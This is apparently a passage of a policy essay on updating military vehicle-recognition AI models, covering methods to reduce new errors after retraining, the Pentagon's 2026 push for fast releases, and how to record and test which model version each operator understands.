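L is the ordinary loss. D, called dissonance, equals L on examples that the old version got right and zero on the rest. The weight λ sets how much new errors matter. Suppose the new model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "tanker" for a picture of a tanker. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. With λ set to 1, the loss doubles to 2.77 if the old version labelled the tanker correctly and stays at 1.39 if it did not, so training puts more weight on preserving the old version's correct answers.

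As Bansal and colleagues raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy. After roughly the halfway point of the curve, each further gain in compatibility reduced accuracy more. They also tried training the new model to copy the old one's probabilities, but this did worse because the old model was less accurate and its confidence scores were unreliable.

Their tests used tables of data about borrowers, patients and offenders, and the same penalty is less dependable on images. Yan and colleagues tested a penalty of the same form as a simple baseline. When they trained a network a second time on the same ImageNet photographs, the penalty cut the negative flip rate (new errors as a share of all test images) only from 6.44 to 5.72 percent. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised the rate from 7.77 to 11.07 percent and made the model less accurate.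 They found it hard to weight the penalty heavily enough to help without making the network memorise its training examples.

Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new model to keep its outputs close to the old one's, with extra weight on examples the old one got right. On ImageNet it cut the negative flip rate to 2.35 percent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 percent. This raises the compatibility score from 0.91 to about 0.97. But the new version would still get wrong 3.4 percent of the images the old one got right, so crews would need short practice under the decision table proposed earlier.

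Averaging the outputs of many networks, in both the old and the new version, cut the rate further, to 1.70 percent. But each version then had 187 million parameters (numbers learned in training) instead of 12 million, which could be too many for a small drone.

For updates that add classes, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* adds a constant to the new classes' raw scores during training, so the network has to learn stronger evidence for the old classes to classify them correctly. The developer removes the constant after training, which leaves the old classes with a wider margin over the new ones. To limit the harm to the new classes, the method also trains the model to imitate both the old version and a separately trained new one.

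This method cut the negative flip rate from 9.15 to 6.09 percent on ImageNet, and from 7.08 to 3.26 percent on a vision transformer, a more modern type of network. Overall error stayed about the same both times. However, half the classes were new, and the published averages imply that error on those classes rose from about 37 to 41 percent on ImageNet and from about 20 to 24 percent on the transformer. The method could therefore preserve crews' knowledge of old vehicles but make the model worse at recognising the new launcher that prompted the update, so testers should report accuracy on new classes separately.

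Many retrainings add images without adding classes. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) addresses that case by blending the weights of the old and new models to limit new errors while keeping the new model's accuracy.

An update can also weaken a model's resistance to deliberate deception. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of a negative flip to cases where the old version withstood an input altered to fool it and the new version does not. A rushed release could make a trick that the enemy had abandoned work again. Before release, testers should test the new version against the decoys and camouflage that the old one handled correctly.

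### The Pentagon's case for speed

In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memo issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for fast releases. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wanted operators' feedback within days and updates that arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt". He also argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The decoy example shows how a fast release could be worthwhile even if the crew is unprepared for it, but the memo contains no data on how fast enemies adapt.

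The memo tells the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for vendors' latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release". This deadline applies to commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems that AI companies sell. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its staff. A targeting model retrained on military footage is normally not released publicly, so the deadline would not apply to it. The deadline could still affect targeting indirectly, because another project in the strategy will develop AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

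The memo's unclassified text does not require anyone to train users before or after a model changes. The closest provisions order plans for hiring and developing AI talent, and require each service and combatant command to appoint a lead who develops new ways of fighting alongside the technology. The Ender's Foundry project is meant to speed up simulation and connect it more closely with development and operations. That could help trainer teams, but the memo sets no deadline for matching a trainer to a fielded model. A separate annex is classified.

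The strategy also leaves in place Directive 3000.09, which requires operators to be trained. But that requirement is Pentagon policy rather than law, and the strategy creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memo names testing and certification among the possible obstacles but does not mention operator training, so it is unclear whether a programme could get a waiver for it.

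Commercial incentives favour speed too. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expects contract awards to depend more on how often a vendor updates its models. A vendor could then gain from releasing a model before crews were ready for it.

### The case for holding a release

Crews who do not know what errors a model makes cannot exercise much control over its labels. An operator who accepts the label "launcher" on a tanker out of habit has little control over the strike, even though he or she approved it. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's strategy does not explicitly withdraw the department's long-stated preference for meaningful human control of weapons.

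Holding a release may also add less delay than it seems. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that security authorisation routinely takes the services three to six months or longer. If crews and trainer teams receive the new version when that review starts, they can prepare while it runs, and the training adds no delay. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes approving low-risk office tools within 72 hours but keeping a full review for targeting systems, which would preserve some of this preparation time. A programme like Project AMMO, which can already deliver models within days, does not have that time.

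However, delaying a release only helps if crews can learn what changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that repeatedly retraining users is always practical. Experts have limited time, an update can change a model's errors in many places at once, and developers often cannot summarise the changes in terms people understand. A programme with these problems would do better to group its updates or penalise new errors than to delay each release for training that teaches crews little.

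A reasonable policy would be to hold routine updates until crews have practised with them, but to release an update at once when the old version is failing because the enemy has changed something. With an urgent release, commanders could impose a temporary rule, such as a second look at every "launcher" label on a vehicle that might be a tanker. In the 1,000-contact example, the rule would have to raise the share of new errors that crews catch from 20 percent to just under 50 percent for immediate release to be worthwhile even if the enemy had changed nothing.

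### Recording which version each operator knows

Before a release, the programme should know which model version is in the weapon and in the trainer, which version each scenario last passed its test on, and which version each operator last trained on. Suppose the weapon and the trainer both have version 20, but the tanker exercise last passed its test on version 18 and the operator last trained on version 16. Although the trainer is current, the exercise needs retesting and the operator needs to learn what changed between versions 16 and 20.

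Courtney proposes a standard record, an "AI bill of materials", that would accompany each model. It would list the model's performance and known biases, its training and test data, how developers produced it, the software it depends on, the results of security tests and the government's rights to use it. The proposal does not cover operators' training files, so a programme would have to add a link to them.

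The training file should record the model's version number, the confidence threshold the operator used, and whether the practice ran on the real model, a surrogate or recorded clips, because all of these affect which errors the operator has seen.

### Asking operators to predict the model's answer

A training file shows that an operator attended a session, but not whether the operator's beliefs changed. To check that, an instructor can play a recorded clip with the model's label hidden and ask the operator to predict the model's label for the vehicle and decide whether to accept it or take a second look. The instructor then reveals the answer.

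Suppose the check uses 40 clips: 20 new errors, ten old errors that the update fixed, and ten cases that did not change. An operator who believes the model is always right would predict all the fixed and unchanged clips correctly and score 20 out of 40, but miss every new error. An operator who still followed the old rules could get only the ten unchanged clips right. The instructor should therefore score the three groups separately, and use clips that did not appear in practice so that operators cannot pass from memory.

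Based on the release calculation, an operator could provisionally pass by anticipating at least 14 of the 20 new errors, which matches the 70 percent catch rate assumed for trained crews. Someone whose true rate was 47.5 percent, the break-even point, would score that well by luck about 4 percent of the time. Running the same check on a few crews before they train would also let the programme replace the assumed 20 percent with a measured figure.

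No published experiment appears to have tested this kind of check on weapon crews. The nearest evidence comes from Solomon and colleagues, whose participants were much better at judging harmful updates after seeing a case where the versions differed sharply. That supports building the check around changed cases, but those participants were choosing between versions rather than predicting answers. Operators may also do better in a classroom than on a mission, where they have less time and are not expecting trick cases.

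If most operators pass the check, the few who fail need more practice. If nearly everyone fails despite good instruction, the model's new errors may follow no pattern that people can learn. In that case more practice would not help, and the programme should return the model to the developer or require crews to check every label in the affected group.
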